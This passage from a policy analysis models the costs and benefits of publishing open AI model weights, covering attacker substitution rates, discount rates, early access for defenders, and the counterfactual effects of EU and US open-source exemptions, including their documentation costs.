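Suppose giving skilled attackers the model today would cause €10 billion of harm over time, and publishing's other effects have a net benefit of €4 billion. If those attackers would never find a substitute, publishing leaves society €6 billion worse off. If they would eventually find one, withholding prevents only the harm they would have done before finding it. The share of the harm that happens regardless is λ_S/(λ_S + ρ), where λ_S is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute and ρ is the rate at which society discounts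 future harm. With the paper's baseline values of 0.95 for λ_S and 0.35 for ρ, that share is 73%. Publishing then adds only €2.7 billion of harm and leaves society €1.3 billion better off.

At that discount rate, the two choices are equal when skilled attackers would wait an average of 1.9 years. But 35% a year is a very high discount rate, and it makes any delay look valuable. At 5%, with the same €10 billion and €4 billion, publishing would be better unless attackers would wait more than 13 years on average. The choice of discount rate can therefore matter more than anything a government learns about attackers.

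The paper also considers giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights. This works only if they secure their systems before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. The baseline assumption is that defenders need about five months on average. If Z.ai had used its two-week delay to give defenders the model first, a given defender would have had about a 9% chance of finishing in time. With a six-month delay, the chance would have been about 60%.

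In the full baseline case, the best policy is to give defenders about 1.7 years of early access and then publish, which does slightly better than publishing at once with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards is best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, hosted access alone in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, hosted access alone is best in 32%. None of these assumptions comes from measured data, so the percentages are not the odds that a policy is right. The paper is more useful for identifying what a government would need to find out, especially how long attackers and defenders would each have to wait.

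### Extra releases and the existing supply

An open-source exemption likewise affects misuse through the releases that would not have happened without it, and large developers' release histories suggest there are few of these. The billions of Qwen downloads and the attacks that GLM-5.3 can build are therefore poor evidence against the EU's exemption, unless the exemption led to those models' release.

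If the exemption does persuade the Nordic-language firm to publish, its model will give a hacker almost nothing new, because anyone can already download Qwen3 or gpt-oss. That holds even for casual attackers, who would gain the most from a release if they had no substitute. Defenders also gain little, except perhaps those who deal with fraud in Nordic languages.

An extra release matters much more if the model is ahead of every other open model. The White House framework raises a greater concern here because it reportedly exempts open models however capable they are. In the earlier example, a dangerous flaw in a downloadable model caused €1.46 billion of harm over two years. If another developer would have published a model with the same flaw six months later, the extra release accounts for only the first six months of harm, about €365 million. If such a model was already available, the extra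 release may add almost no harm.

This argument can excuse releases that are harmful in combination. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects the others to publish. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, although together they make the capability public. A rule that applied to all five could prevent harm that no developer could prevent alone. But Chinese companies currently publish the most capable open models, so if an American or European rule stopped only domestic developers, attackers could still use the Chinese models.

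The exemption's effect on documentation is different because it extends to models that developers would have published anyway. Suppose 100 models qualify for the EU exemption and only three were published because of it. The developers of the other 97 save €42,000 each, or about €4.1 million in total. If 50 companies build on each of those 97 models, and each company spends €2,000 finding out what the missing documents would have contained, they spend €9.7 million in total. With 20 companies per model, they would spend €3.9 million, slightly less than the developers save. The exemption's cost therefore rises with the number of companies using a model, and is highest for popular models like Qwen.
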